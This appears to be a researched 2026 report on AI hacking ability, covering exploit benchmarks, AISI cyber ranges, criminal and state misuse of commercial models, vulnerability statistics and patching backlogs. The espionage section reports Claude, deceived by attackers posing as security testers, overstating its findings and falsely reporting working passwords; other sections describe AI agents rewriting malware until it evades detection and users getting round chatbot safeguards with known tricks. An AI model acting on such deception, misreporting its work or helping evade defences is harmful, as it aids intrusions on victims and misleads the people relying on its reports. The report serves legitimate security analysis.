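Mythos Preview's results on curl were much less impressive. In May, it found one low-severity vulnerability in about 178,000 lines of code. Epoch AI took this as a sign that earlier AI tools had already found everything in curl that Mythos Preview could have found.

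That may be true, but others found many more vulnerabilities in curl. Stenberg wrote on his blog in *curl up 2026 summary* (2026) that by late May, halfway to the next release, the curl team had confirmed a record twelve vulnerabilities for it. SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* reported that one release fixed 18 vulnerabilities, four of them of medium severity. AISLE had found several of these with its own AI system, including one that dated from 2001 and so must have been in the code when Mythos Preview searched it. Later in the year, Anthropic's OSS-Scanner found a high-severity flaw that Stenberg counted among the worst in curl for a long time.

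The short list in May came from a single scan, which someone else ran for Stenberg. A longer search might have found more, so the list did not mean that curl was nearly free of flaws. But it also doesn't support the idea that Mythos Preview could find flaws that other tools could not. Other tools found flaws in curl that Mythos Preview had missed.

The public record of vulnerabilities initially appears to support Anthropic. Epoch AI counted the high- and critical-severity CVEs at 21 notable organisations and found that the number was 142 percent above the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262 percent above it in May. Epoch expected the numbers to keep growing because flaws take time to reach the public catalogue.

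But when these organisations got a better model in April, many also got a share of Anthropic's $100 million in usage credits. OpenAI had a similar programme called Daybreak. A company that searches ten times as much code as the year before will find more flaws even if its model is no better. To separate the two effects, someone would have to give an old model and a new one the same code and the same budget. Epoch knew of no public test that did this and was still hard enough to tell the best models apart.

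The closest comparison was on a private Anthropic test in which a model has to find a flaw on its own and counts as partly successful if it can at least crash the program. Mythos Preview did clearly better than Opus 4.8, a successor to Opus 4.6, but not by a margin that would normally alarm finance ministers. It was at least partly successful 76.7 percent of the time, compared with 61.5 percent for Opus 4.8.

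Epoch concluded that Mythos Preview was very good at finding flaws, perhaps as good as an elite human researcher, but that earlier models had been very good too. It thought the main practical gains were fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws were serious. The model's skill at writing exploits probably contributed to both, since a working exploit proves that a flaw is real. This could still be a large improvement for the overworked maintainers the sceptics worried about, who spend so much of their time checking reports.

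### Turning flaws into exploits

The comparisons are much more lopsided when the model has to exploit a flaw. In Anthropic's best-known example, Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits for Firefox, while Opus 4.6 produced two in several hundred attempts. Both models worked from flaws that Opus 4.6 had found in the browser's JavaScript engine and that Mozilla fixed in the next version. In 29 more cases, Mythos Preview got partway by gaining control of the processor's registers, the small stores that hold what a program is working on. The figure of 181 counts successful attempts, not different flaws.

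Anthropic's second comparison covered many more programs. Its researchers regularly test models on about a thousand open-source projects from OSS-Fuzz. They give a model one try at each of roughly 7,000 places where data enters these programs and grade the worst crash it can cause on a scale from 1 to 5. A 1 means the program simply crashes, and a 5 means the attacker takes complete control of what the program does next.

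Opus 4.6 and a smaller model, Sonnet 4.6, each reached the first rung in 150 to 175 cases, the second in about 100, and the third only once. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes on the first two rungs and a handful on the third and fourth. It also reached the top rung in ten fully patched programs, finding a way to take over each one. Ten out of 7,000 is a tiny share, but the older models had never reached that rung.

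Anthropic designed and ran both of these comparisons itself. In May, university researchers published two more tests. In *ExploitBench*, Lee and Brumley (2026) chose 41 known flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, and left its usual defences on. They gave each model the patch as well as the flawed code, so the test was whether it could attack an N-day. Google offers $10,000 to the first person to submit a working exploit for any of these flaws, a sign of how hard specialists find the work.

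Most earlier tests had counted a crash as success. Lee and Brumley instead defined 16 abilities that an attacker gains during an attack, from reaching the faulty line of code to running any code. A program checked each ability using values that changed every time, so a model could not pass by guessing or by claiming success. Each model had 300 turns, each consisting of one round of thinking followed by one action.

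The public models could usually reach the faulty code and cause a crash, but almost never got much further. Mythos Preview exploited 18 of the 41 flaws to run its own code. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) puts the total at 21 after adding runs in which the harness sometimes encouraged the model to keep going. GPT-5.5 was the only other model to get that far, with one flaw in Lee and Brumley's paper and two in later results reported in The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits*. On average, Mythos Preview gained 9.9 of the 16 abilities and GPT-5.5 gained 5.5.

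Lee also studied some of the exploits himself. One used an approach he had once discussed with the person who wrote an existing exploit for the same flaw. The two had quickly dismissed it as too complex, and nobody had published the technique for that flaw, but Mythos Preview made it work.

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) used a larger and more varied set of 898 real flaws in ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel. For each flaw, the researchers gave the model an input that triggered it and two hours to turn that input into an exploit that could retrieve a hidden string. An AI judge then checked that the model had used the intended flaw and not an easier one nearby. The researchers switched off the standard defences for the main test, then switched them back on and repeated the tasks each model had solved.

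| Model | Flaws exploited without defences | Of these, still exploited with defences |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 3 |
| Opus 4.6 | 15 | 0 |

Mythos Preview exploited 157 flaws, more than ten times as many as the 15 exploited by Anthropic's previous best model. The jump was smaller for the field as a whole, because GPT-5.5 exploited 120 and did better than Mythos Preview on Linux, with 22 flaws to 12. The defences stopped most of the attacks, but they stopped a smaller share of Mythos Preview's than of GPT-5.5's. Mythos Preview had about a third more successes than GPT-5.5 without the defences and more than twice as many with them.

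Mythos Preview might have done better with more time. Given six hours per flaw, it was still solving new tasks at the end, whereas Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first half hour. No model could have scored the full 898, since only 60 to 70 percent of the flaws could lead to an exploit of this kind, according to what the test's designers told Epoch AI.

Test conditions differed between the models. Cheng and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, wrote that all models had identical prompts, but Wang and colleagues reported that Mythos Preview had an extra file of instructions. Anthropic also ran the Claude tests itself and used only a Claude model as the judge, while most other models had two judges. In a check against human experts, the Claude judge made two mistakes in 58 cases, both in the attacker's favour. These differences might account for a few flaws in the 37-flaw gap between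 Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, but not for the gap between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, which had the same judge.

Wang and colleagues ran their main experiments with the models' safeguards off. When they switched OpenAI's ordinary filters back on, GPT-5.5 made no progress towards an exploit on any task.

Cheng and colleagues also tested models on smart contracts, programs that hold and move cryptocurrency. In a simulation based on 12 real thefts from 2026, each model had to find the flaws and exploit them. Mythos Preview stole $35 million with eight tries at each contract, about 75 percent more than the next-best model. The dollar gap exaggerates its lead, because a few contracts held most of the money. Mythos Preview was ahead largely because it was the only model to exploit all 12.

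### Thirty-two steps in a row

An exploit gets an attacker into one program, but taking over a company's network can require dozens of further steps. AISI tested both single skills and whole attacks in April. Mythos Preview succeeded 73 percent of the time on AISI's expert-level capture-the-flag tasks. No model could complete any of these tasks before April 2025. Mythos Preview also finished a 32-step takeover of a simulated company network in three of ten attempts, completing 22 steps on average. The next-best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished.

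Small differences in reliability have large effects in a long attack. Suppose that every step has the same chance of success, that the steps are independent and that one failure ends the attack. The chance of finishing is then the chance of success at one step multiplied by itself 32 times:

| Chance of success at each step | Chance of completing all 32 steps |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3% |
| 93% | 10% |
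| 96.3% | 30% |
| 98.4% | 60% |
| 99.5% | 85% |

A model that succeeds 93 percent of the time at each step finishes only a third as often as one that succeeds 96.3 percent of the time. On the same assumptions, the real models' averages of 16 and 22 steps correspond to success rates of about 95.4 and 97.6 percent per step. At each step, the first model ever to finish may therefore have been only about two percentage points more reliable than one that never did, which means it failed about half as often.

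These assumptions are crude. A model can retry a failed step, and some steps are much harder than others, so several attempts may get stuck in the same place. But a modest gain at each step can still decide whether an attack works at all, which may help explain why two British authorities described AISI's results so differently in April. The ministers wrote that Mythos was "substantially" more capable than earlier models, while Ofcom wrote "incrementally".

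The test was also easier than most real attacks. The simulated network was small and had no defenders, and the model started with access to it. The model could not complete AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on an industrial control system. It got stuck in the ordinary office computers before it reached any industrial equipment, so the failure didn't prove it was bad at attacking that equipment.

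AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reported results for a newer version of Mythos Preview than the early one AISI had been testing. The newer version completed the company network in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower, which no model had solved before, in three of ten. GPT-5.5 completed the company network in three of ten. With only ten attempts each, luck alone could easily produce the difference between three and six, but the new version's success at Cooling Tower makes a real improvement more likely.

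AISI also estimates the length of the longest hacking tasks a model can complete at least 80 percent of the time, measuring length by how long a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then both did much better than the faster trend predicted. AISI could not say how much better, because its tasks were too easy. Only six would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time.

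### Seven months ahead of the trend

In June, Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests of hacking ability, most of them about exploits, into a single index. The best models' scores had been rising along a fairly straight line since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that line, reaching a level in April that would have been expected in November. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

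Both estimates are rough. Epoch's 90 percent intervals overlap, running from 3 to 13 months for Mythos Preview and from 1 to 5 months for GPT-5.5. Much of the lead also comes from a few tests, including the smart contracts and the two university tests, in which Anthropic ran its own models. But AISI's cyber ranges also contributed to the lead, and Anthropic took no part in running them.

Epoch's analysis also explains why informed people disagreed about whether Mythos Preview was special. Some of the early comparisons used the early version, which was about as good as GPT-5.5. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, for example, reported AISI's finding that both completed around 22 of the 32 steps. The version that Glasswing participants received in April was much stronger. Both models also scored close to the maximum on several older tests, so the gap became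 clear only on harder ones such as ExploitBench.

Anthropic was right that Mythos was a large advance in writing exploits, though OpenAI was not far behind. The sceptics were partly right about finding flaws, because cheaper models could already do a lot of that. The alarm is easier to understand if attackers could already find more flaws than they had the skill to exploit, because a model that writes exploits gives them the skill they lacked.

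### Later models

Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, said in May that Mythos would "probably look quite dumb" within a year compared with newer models, The Decoder reported. Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June, was only a modest improvement. It succeeded 36.7 percent of the time in the security company Irregular's test of complete attacks, compared with 29.2 percent for Mythos Preview, according to Epoch AI.

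A much bigger change came from OpenAI. On 1 December AISI published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which describes a new range called Zero Energy. The designers of AISI's earlier ranges had arranged weaknesses into a path for the attacker. For Zero Energy, AISI built a company network with security in mind, had the design reviewed and deliberately planted no way in. A model had to find a route that the designers did not know about.

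AISI had expected this test to last "for a lot longer" (Shanklin, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*), but both models named in the report's title beat it (Kovacs, 2026, *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*). GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts without human help. The UK NCSC responded by telling organisations to reassess their resilience now (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

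The quickest attempt took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). In April, at Glasswing prices, each successful takeover of the easier network would have cost at least $8,000 if every attempt had used its full allowance. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because the first covers only the quickest attempt and the second includes the cost of failed attempts, spread over the successes. But the fall in cost is too large for this difference to explain.

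Thesis9 also points out that a mistake in the setup gave the model a head start, and that AISI had switched off the model's safeguards against hacking. As in April, no security team was trying to stop it.

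## Whether criminals and states use such abilities

Real attackers, unlike the models in AISI's tests, have to choose victims, avoid detection and get something out of the break-in. In 2026 criminals and spies used AI in serious attacks. None of the documented attacks is known to have involved Mythos, and most of the damage came from familiar methods that AI let attackers carry out faster and with fewer people.

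### What criminals write on their forums

The best evidence about ordinary cybercriminals comes from the study by Hughes and colleagues that Ben Collier presented at the CETaS showcase. They searched CrimeBB, a University of Cambridge archive of more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels, for terms such as "GPT", "Claude" and "vibe coding" (asking an AI model in plain language to write a program). They kept the discussions that began after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, which left 97,895 threads up to 10 December 2025.

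Software sorted the threads by topic, a language model picked out those about coding with AI, and two researchers read about 3,200 threads, including several random samples. One researcher also read more than 20,000 other discussions. The threads that the language model picked made up less than 3 percent of the total, and about one in five of these was about something else. The random samples were important because the picked threads, read alone, gave the impression that criminals were busy coding with AI.

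Members of the forums had shown great interest in "dark AI", chatbots that sellers advertise as having no safety limits. But they mostly asked for free access or speculated about the future, and the researchers found hardly anyone describing a success. The apparent developers of one such product withdrew it and admitted that anyone could get the same results from ChatGPT with a well-known trick. By late 2024, people trying to get round the limits of mainstream chatbots complained that a working method lasted a week at most. Hughes and colleagues are very critical of the AI industry, but they concluded that its safeguards were making large-scale misuse harder.

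AI coding tools mainly helped people who could already program. Beginners could not spot the model's mistakes and did better with ready-made attack scripts from the forums. When one member showed off a way to disguise malware with AI, another replied that a security analyst facing such work could go home after an hour. The researchers found no credible account of anyone using a model to find a new vulnerability. AI made more difference to high-volume schemes such as romance scams, social media bots and websites filled with text to earn advertising money. According to Computer Weekly, Collier told the showcase that "most of the coding involved in cyber crime isn't hacking" but the same administration and basic engineering that any small startup needs.

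If a lack of technical skill isn't holding most of these people back, a model that supplies that skill will not turn many of them into dangerous hackers. But data from 2025 can't show whether this is true in 2026. Even Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best public model before Mythos, could rarely write a working exploit, so criminals who ignored AI exploits in 2025 had no working ones to use.

The researchers later added discussions up to 10 July 2026, for a total of 175,290 threads. From January, many forum members took up Claude, as ordinary programmers did, but mostly for routine coding. Many announced that they had finished a project with AI's help and then complained that they couldn't make money from it. The researchers still found no evidence of "major structural disruption" on the hacking side of cybercrime, and their main advice to policymakers and police was "don't panic".

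Anyone can join these forums, so the study provides little evidence about closed criminal groups and none about intelligence agencies. A criminal with a profitable new method also has good reason to keep it secret. The researchers reply that if the tools worked, someone would soon be selling them or giving lessons. That is a good argument about beginners but a weak one about ransomware gangs. The University of Edinburgh's headline, *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals*, is therefore too broad.

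### The Chinese espionage campaign of 2025

AI companies can see some activity that forum researchers can't, because attackers who use a commercial model leave a record with its developer. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) describes an operation the company detected that September. A group that the company attributed to the Chinese state used Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful break-ins.

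People chose the targets. Copies of Claude then searched for weaknesses, wrote attack code, tried stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by its value to an intelligence service. They waited for a person's approval before starting an attack, using stolen passwords to go further into a network or taking data out. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes. The attackers had told Claude it was helping with legitimate security tests.

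Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. If people do only 10 to 20 percent, the same staff can run five to ten times as many operations, provided nothing else limits them. This is the effect expected from the labour-cost argument. But Claude reported having passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries. The attackers had to check its results, which must have used up some of the time they saved. Anthropic called such errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

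Other researchers doubted that the campaign was as significant as Anthropic suggested. Hughes and colleagues cite a rebuttal based on the campaign's high failure rate, and note wider scepticism about whether such efficiency gains make much difference. The group relied mostly on standard open-source hacking tools, so the AI's contribution was to organise and operate them. Anthropic also named no victims and published no technical traces, such as the addresses of the attackers' servers, that outsiders could use to check its account. The campaign probably took place much as described, but Anthropic based its estimate of the AI's share, 80 to 90 percent, on the pace and volume of requests, which only the company could see.

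Mythos played no part. Anthropic's own staff did not get an early version of it until five months after the company detected the campaign.

### A crime group's zero-day

On 11 May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported that prominent criminal groups had a zero-day exploit for a popular open-source system administration tool and were planning to use it to attack many victims at once. The exploit bypassed the tool's second login check, though the attackers still needed a valid password. Google alerted the software's maker and thinks it may have stopped the attack before it began. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the criminals' own mistakes had probably hindered them too.

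Google had "high confidence" that the criminals had used an AI model both to find the flaw and to write the exploit. Its main evidence was the style of the code, which had textbook formatting, a lot of explanation suited to a student, and an invented severity score. This is good evidence that a model wrote the code, but a person could have found the flaw and used the model only for the programming. Google also pointed out that the flaw was a logic error, which fuzzers tend to miss and language models are good at spotting, so it is plausible that AI found it. SiliconANGLE went too far in calling this the first "confirmed" case, since Google said only that it believed AI had developed the exploit.

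Google did not think the criminals had used its own model, Gemini, and did not name another. It published no evidence that they had used Mythos, which only selected organisations had at the time, so they more likely used a publicly available model. If they did, withholding Mythos could not have prevented this attack.

Google also reported that APT45, a state-backed North Korean group, sent a model thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and test exploits for them. Google thought building such a large collection of exploits would have been impractical without AI. It said another group, with suspected links to China, used AI agents against a Japanese technology company and an East Asian cybersecurity platform. But attackers most often used language models for research and troubleshooting, as other users do.

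### Spies, extortionists and a lone hacktivist

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, is the most detailed public record of such attacks. It covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The attackers used Anthropic's widely available Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found only one case of misuse involving its strongest models, which include Mythos. That case was an attempt at distillation, which is training one model on another's answers to copy its abilities.

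One group of spies appeared to be Midnight Blizzard, which Western governments link to Russian intelligence. It targeted more than 20 organisations, most of them in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. AI set up fake login pages, helped break into email accounts and sorted hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. When security software detected the group's malware, AI agents rewrote it until it was no longer detected. People chose the targets and otherwise stepped in mainly to adjust the agents' instructions. The group copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components and took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority. Microsoft had described one of the group's methods in July. That supports Anthropic's account of the break-ins, but not necessarily its account of how much the AI did.

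Some of the criminals in the report were suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and demanding money not to publish it. They took more than a terabyte of data from one technology provider, including millions of payment card records. Another suspected affiliate broke into a software company and used that access to reach the data of about 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. Some attacks went from first access to large-scale theft within hours. Most began with a stolen or carelessly exposed password or access key, so the attackers seldom needed a new software flaw. According to Anthropic, they often did not understand the systems they were stealing from and left the details to the model.

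In the spring of 2026, a single French-speaking activist attacked European political parties, news organisations and think tanks, and got into at least 14 of 42 targets. The activist stole records of donors and members, and about 140,000 records from a campaign platform that included people's political opinions. The activist also built a website where anyone could look up people connected with the targeted political movement. Claude helped write an exploit for a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, software that runs many websites, and the exploit worked on at least four sites.

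Anthropic presents this as a case of AI turning a low-level activist into a serious threat. How true that is depends on how skilled the person already was, and someone who could direct a team of AI agents for a month may not have been a beginner.

A Chinese-speaking group came closest to what people feared from Mythos. Its members probably lived in Changsha, and two of them were undergraduates. They set Claude to search security products and network equipment for new flaws around the clock. The group's laboratory tests confirmed several previously unknown flaws, and one search produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. The group also had working exploits for several families of network equipment and tried to use them against government organisations. People built the system, reviewed what it found and took over during break-ins. The group targeted about 50 organisations. It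 stole students' personal data from an education company and citizens' addresses from a government agency in Southeast Asia.

If Anthropic's account is right, students with a commercial model were already doing a smaller version of what Carlini and colleagues had done with Mythos Preview. Criminals also wanted to steal Anthropic's unreleased models. One Russian-speaking criminal tried more than a dozen ways to reach a pre-release Claude model, but all of them failed.

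These cases are better documented than the 2025 campaign, because Anthropic published technical traces for several of them. But the company chose them as the most notable, so they are not typical. It banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and most of those cases were probably less dramatic. Anthropic also cannot see what attackers do with other companies' models.

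Anthropic concluded that sophisticated attacks "no longer require sophisticated attackers", which seems to contradict the forum study. This may be because the forums include many people who tried AI and got little from it, whereas Anthropic picked out the few who did the most damage. The company also conceded that none of the operations depended on an entirely new technique, and that a human had directed every step in several of the most serious ones. That fits CSIS's view that AI mostly makes familiar attacks faster and cheaper, which still increases the risk to organisations that were previously not worth the effort of attacking.

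### Breaches and exploited flaws

Individual cases can't show whether attacks as a whole have increased. As one measure, Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) reports that 31 percent of breaches in the company's latest annual survey began with an attacker exploiting a flaw. Flaws overtook stolen passwords for the first time in the survey's 19 years. Stolen passwords had led the previous edition at 22 percent.

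Verizon's figure weakens the sceptics' argument that attackers mostly log in and have little use for new flaws. But it can't be an effect of Mythos, because the incidents took place between November 2024 and October 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026).

More recently, VulnCheck, a company that tracks which flaws attackers use, had counted 100,222 CVEs for 2026 by 13 November, according to *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026). Another count put the year's total at 97,664, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. VulnCheck's Josh Bressers thinks searches with AI are behind most of what the company is seeing. Anthropic's own searches account for only 442 of the year's CVEs, less than half a percent.

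VulnCheck also said that the share of flaws that attackers exploit was holding steady at about 1.4 percent. That sounds reassuring, but a steady share of a doubled total is a doubled number:

1.4% of 50,000 = 700  
1.4% of 100,000 = 1,400

VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) says the share of CVEs that were exploited fell from 1.9 percent in the first half of 2025 to 1.4 percent a year later. Had the share stayed the same, the number of exploited flaws would have doubled. VulnCheck (2026) recorded 884 newly exploited flaws in 2025. If the 1.4 percent applies to all the CVEs published by mid-November 2026, the total for 2026 had reached about 1,400 by then, nearly 60 percent more than in all of 2025.

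Even that may be too high. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, found only 495 newly exploited flaws in the first six months of 2026. To reach 1,400 by mid-November, attackers would have had to start exploiting about 900 more in four and a half months, well over twice the earlier monthly rate. The percentage is also only a ratio of two counts, because some flaws first exploited in 2026 had entered the catalogue years before.

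Google and Talos, Cisco's security research unit, found the same general pattern. *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026) reports the Talos count, which uses CISA's list of exploited flaws. *Google* (Greig, 2026) reports Google's findings.

| Who counted | Flaws disclosed | Flaws newly exploited |
|---|---|---|
| VulnCheck, first half of 2026 compared with the previous six months | up 45% | up 10% |
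| Talos, October 2026, compared with a year earlier | up 105% | up 37% |
| Google, January to August 2026 | monthly number doubled during the period | 141, compared with 127 in all of 2025 |

Google's figures imply that attackers exploited about two-thirds more flaws per month than in 2025. All three counts show attackers using more flaws than before, but none shows exploitation growing as fast as disclosure. In an extreme example, Microsoft's October updates covered 1,415 flaws, and attackers were known to have exploited only one.

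### Did AI cause the increase?

AI could have increased exploitation even if no attacker used it. Researchers and software makers found many more flaws with AI and published them, which gave attackers more N-days to choose from. Attackers may also have used AI to turn those published flaws into exploits. Google thought the increase came mainly from known flaws rather than from many new zero-days. Its analyst Kelli Vanderlee said attackers may have found it easier to have AI study patches than to look for new flaws.

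VulnCheck's data show no sign that attackers were using large numbers of AI-discovered zero-days by June 2026, though the count leaves out any that nobody had noticed. In 2025, attackers were already using about 29 percent of the exploited flaws, or roughly 128 per half-year, by the day the flaws entered the catalogue. In the first half of 2026, the figure was 23 percent, or roughly 116 flaws.

Some of the increase may have nothing to do with AI. A third of the exploited flaws in the first half of 2026 were in software for managing websites, many of them in add-ons for WordPress. Garrity thinks the growth in exploited flaws since 2024 came largely from security companies cataloguing more flaws in these add-ons. Attackers may have been using such flaws before anyone counted them.

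Garrity also looked at 1,061 flaws that people had found with AI's help. Attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3 percent, about the same share as for other flaws. They had exploited only one of the 126 catalogued flaws that he attributed to Anthropic. He concluded that the evidence so far did not justify the hype and that the impact had been "real but modest".

This is good evidence that defenders have not been giving attackers an unusually dangerous set of flaws. It is much weaker evidence of how attackers themselves use AI, because the 1,061 flaws were all found with AI and then reported. A criminal who finds a flaw with AI keeps it secret, and if a victim later discovers the attack, the records of the flaw won't show how the criminal found it.

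### Why a quiet year proves little

No documented AI attack closed hospitals or stopped a country's payments, the outcomes the most alarmed people had feared. But Anthropic first restricted Mythos and then sold it with safeguards, so the year's evidence is mostly about what attackers could do with weaker or safeguarded models.

Attackers also hide their tools. After a break-in, a company can often work out what happened on its network, but it rarely learns what software the attacker used to prepare. Google recognised AI's work in May because the criminals had left the model's explanations in their code, and more careful criminals would have deleted them. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer leaves no record with an AI company. Spies hope that their victims never notice anything. The published cases are therefore a minimum, and nobody knows how many more there are.

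How much a quiet year should change someone's mind depends on what they expected. Suppose, using invented numbers, that someone began 2026 thinking the alarm was equally likely to be justified or overstated. They expected a 30 percent chance of a visible disaster by December if it was justified, because access was restricted, and a 5 percent chance if it was overstated. A year without a disaster should lower their belief that the alarm was justified from 50 percent to about 42 percent. If they had instead expected a 90 percent chance of disaster if the alarm was justified, their belief should fall to about 10 percent. A quiet year is therefore strong evidence against predictions of immediate catastrophe, but only weak evidence against predictions that the danger would come once such models spread.

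The calm also doesn't prove that Anthropic's restrictions worked, since the year would have been just as quiet if criminals had never had much use for Mythos. Criminals who want money also have little reason to cause a catastrophe, because it brings the police and may leave nobody able to pay. Kaiser said ransomware gangs were doing well without AI. If a better model helps them, the most likely result is more victims of ordinary extortion, many of whom will pay and say nothing.

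## Whether flaws can be fixed faster than they are exploited

If Google is right that attackers in 2026 gained mainly from flaws that were already public, much depends on how quickly software makers write fixes and owners install them. Software makers have to release a patch before attackers find the flaw on their own, and owners then have to install it before attackers work out the flaw from the patch. By late 2026, some large companies were fixing flaws at a rate that would have seemed impossible a year earlier, but volunteer projects were falling behind. There were few good figures on how quickly owners installed the fixes.

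### Where the time goes

The first delay comes from checking that a suspected flaw is real. Anthropic passes many of the suspected flaws it finds in open-source software to outside security firms, which try to reproduce each one and write a report if they succeed. Someone else may find a flaw while it waits to be checked. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 18 flaws that maintainers had already patched by the time Anthropic reported them. An attacker could have found those flaws in the same weeks.

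Someone also has to grade the flaw, because maintainers use the grade to decide what to fix first. Garrity found that, of the findings both Claude and the maintainers had graded, Claude rated 91.5 percent high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3 percent that high. Even an accurate grade is a poor guide to what attackers will use. Microsoft's November update fixed 63 critical flaws, but the only flaw it fixed that attackers were known to be using was in the email program Outlook. That flaw scored 6.5 out of 10, too low for either of the top two grades, as Greig (2026) reported in *Microsoft’s Patch Tuesday surpasses 1,000 bugs for second month in a row*.

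To write the fix, a maintainer has to understand the underlying mistake and correct it without breaking anything users rely on. The maintainer then tests the change on different systems and settings, agrees on a release date with whoever reported the flaw, and tells everyone whose products include the code. The Cloud Security Alliance, which described these steps in a June research note, pointed out that volunteers or small teams without a security budget maintain most open-source software. Anthropic tries to attach a suggested patch to its reports, which saves maintainers some of the writing, but they still have to do most of the testing.

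Owners then often test the update again, because a change to Windows can stop another program from working. They may also have to wait for a convenient time to restart their machines.

During this last stage, the patch itself helps attackers find the flaw. If it adds a check on the length of incoming requests, for example, attackers can infer that unpatched servers accept requests that are too long. With closed software, an attacker has to compare the old and new versions of the finished program, which is slow for a person but much easier with a capable model. With open-source software, the fix may be visible in the public code before users can install a release that contains it.

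In the invented example below, 1,000 machines need a patch. The table gives the number still open to attack when a working exploit appears.

| Exploit appears | Owners update half the remaining machines every 10 days | Owners update half the remaining machines every 2 days |
|---|---|---|
| 20 days after the patch | 250 | 1 |
| 5 days after the patch | 707 | 177 |
| 1 day after the patch | 933 | 707 |

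If attackers become five times faster, owners also have to become five times faster to keep the number of exposed machines at 707. Mythos Preview wrote one of its more complicated Linux exploits in under a day, so the bottom row is realistic for at least some flaws.

### From 23,019 suspected flaws to 97 patches

Anthropic's figures of 22 May show where the process of fixing flaws stalled. By then the company had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects with Mythos Preview. It gave detailed figures for flaws graded high or critical, while its public dashboard covered all severities. eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags* reported both sets of figures.

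| | High or critical | All severities |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected by the model | 6,202 | 23,019 |
| Checked and found to be real | 1,587 | 1,726 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 | 1,596 |
| Patched | 75 | 97 |
| Patched, with a public advisory | 65 | 88 |

The large drop between the first two rows is mostly due to a backlog. People had checked only 1,752 of the 6,202 flaws that the model rated serious. They found that 1,587 were real and that 1,094 were high or critical in severity. Anthropic had yet to report another 827 confirmed serious flaws.

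Anthropic sent 1,129 of its 1,596 reports without human review because some maintainers had asked for findings straight away. The model had rated 175 of these unreviewed findings as serious.

Maintainers had patched 14 percent of the serious flaws Anthropic reported to them (75 of 530) and 2 percent of the less serious ones (22 of 1,066). They seem to have dealt with the serious reports first. The Cloud Security Alliance noted that they had patched less than one percent of everything the model found, which is accurate but unfair to the maintainers because it includes flaws that nobody had told them about.

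Anthropic also projected that its search so far would turn out to have found nearly 3,900 serious flaws. It assumed that the unchecked findings were as good as the checked ones:

1,094 ÷ 1,752 = 62.4%  
62.4% of 6,202 = about 3,870

The assumption may be too generous. If the reviewers began with the findings that looked worst, the 4,450 still unchecked would be less likely to be serious. If only 40 percent of those were serious, the total would be about 2,900. The maintainers' lower grades also suggest that fewer would count as serious. But the projection leaves out any serious flaws that the model wrongly graded as medium or low. It is a reasonable rough estimate, but no person had yet checked most of the findings it is based on.

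Anthropic gave three reasons for the small number of patches. Most maintainers were still early in the 90 days allowed by its disclosure policy. Some had probably fixed flaws without announcing it, so Anthropic had to look for those patches itself and may have missed some. Its reports were also adding to the work of maintainers who already had too much to do. This partly answers Schneier, who found it "weird" in June that almost none of the flaws had a patch.

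Anthropic said that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. But that average can include only flaws that already have a patch. In May, 86 percent of the serious flaws Anthropic had reported still had no patch, so the true average was probably much longer.

### Companies that fix their own code

Repairs went much faster where the people searching for flaws also owned the code. Mozilla made 271 fixes in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had made in Firefox 148 with the help of Opus 4.6. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reported 22 vulnerabilities from that earlier search, which took two weeks. Mozilla's developers know the code, decide when to release a new version and can send it to most users automatically.

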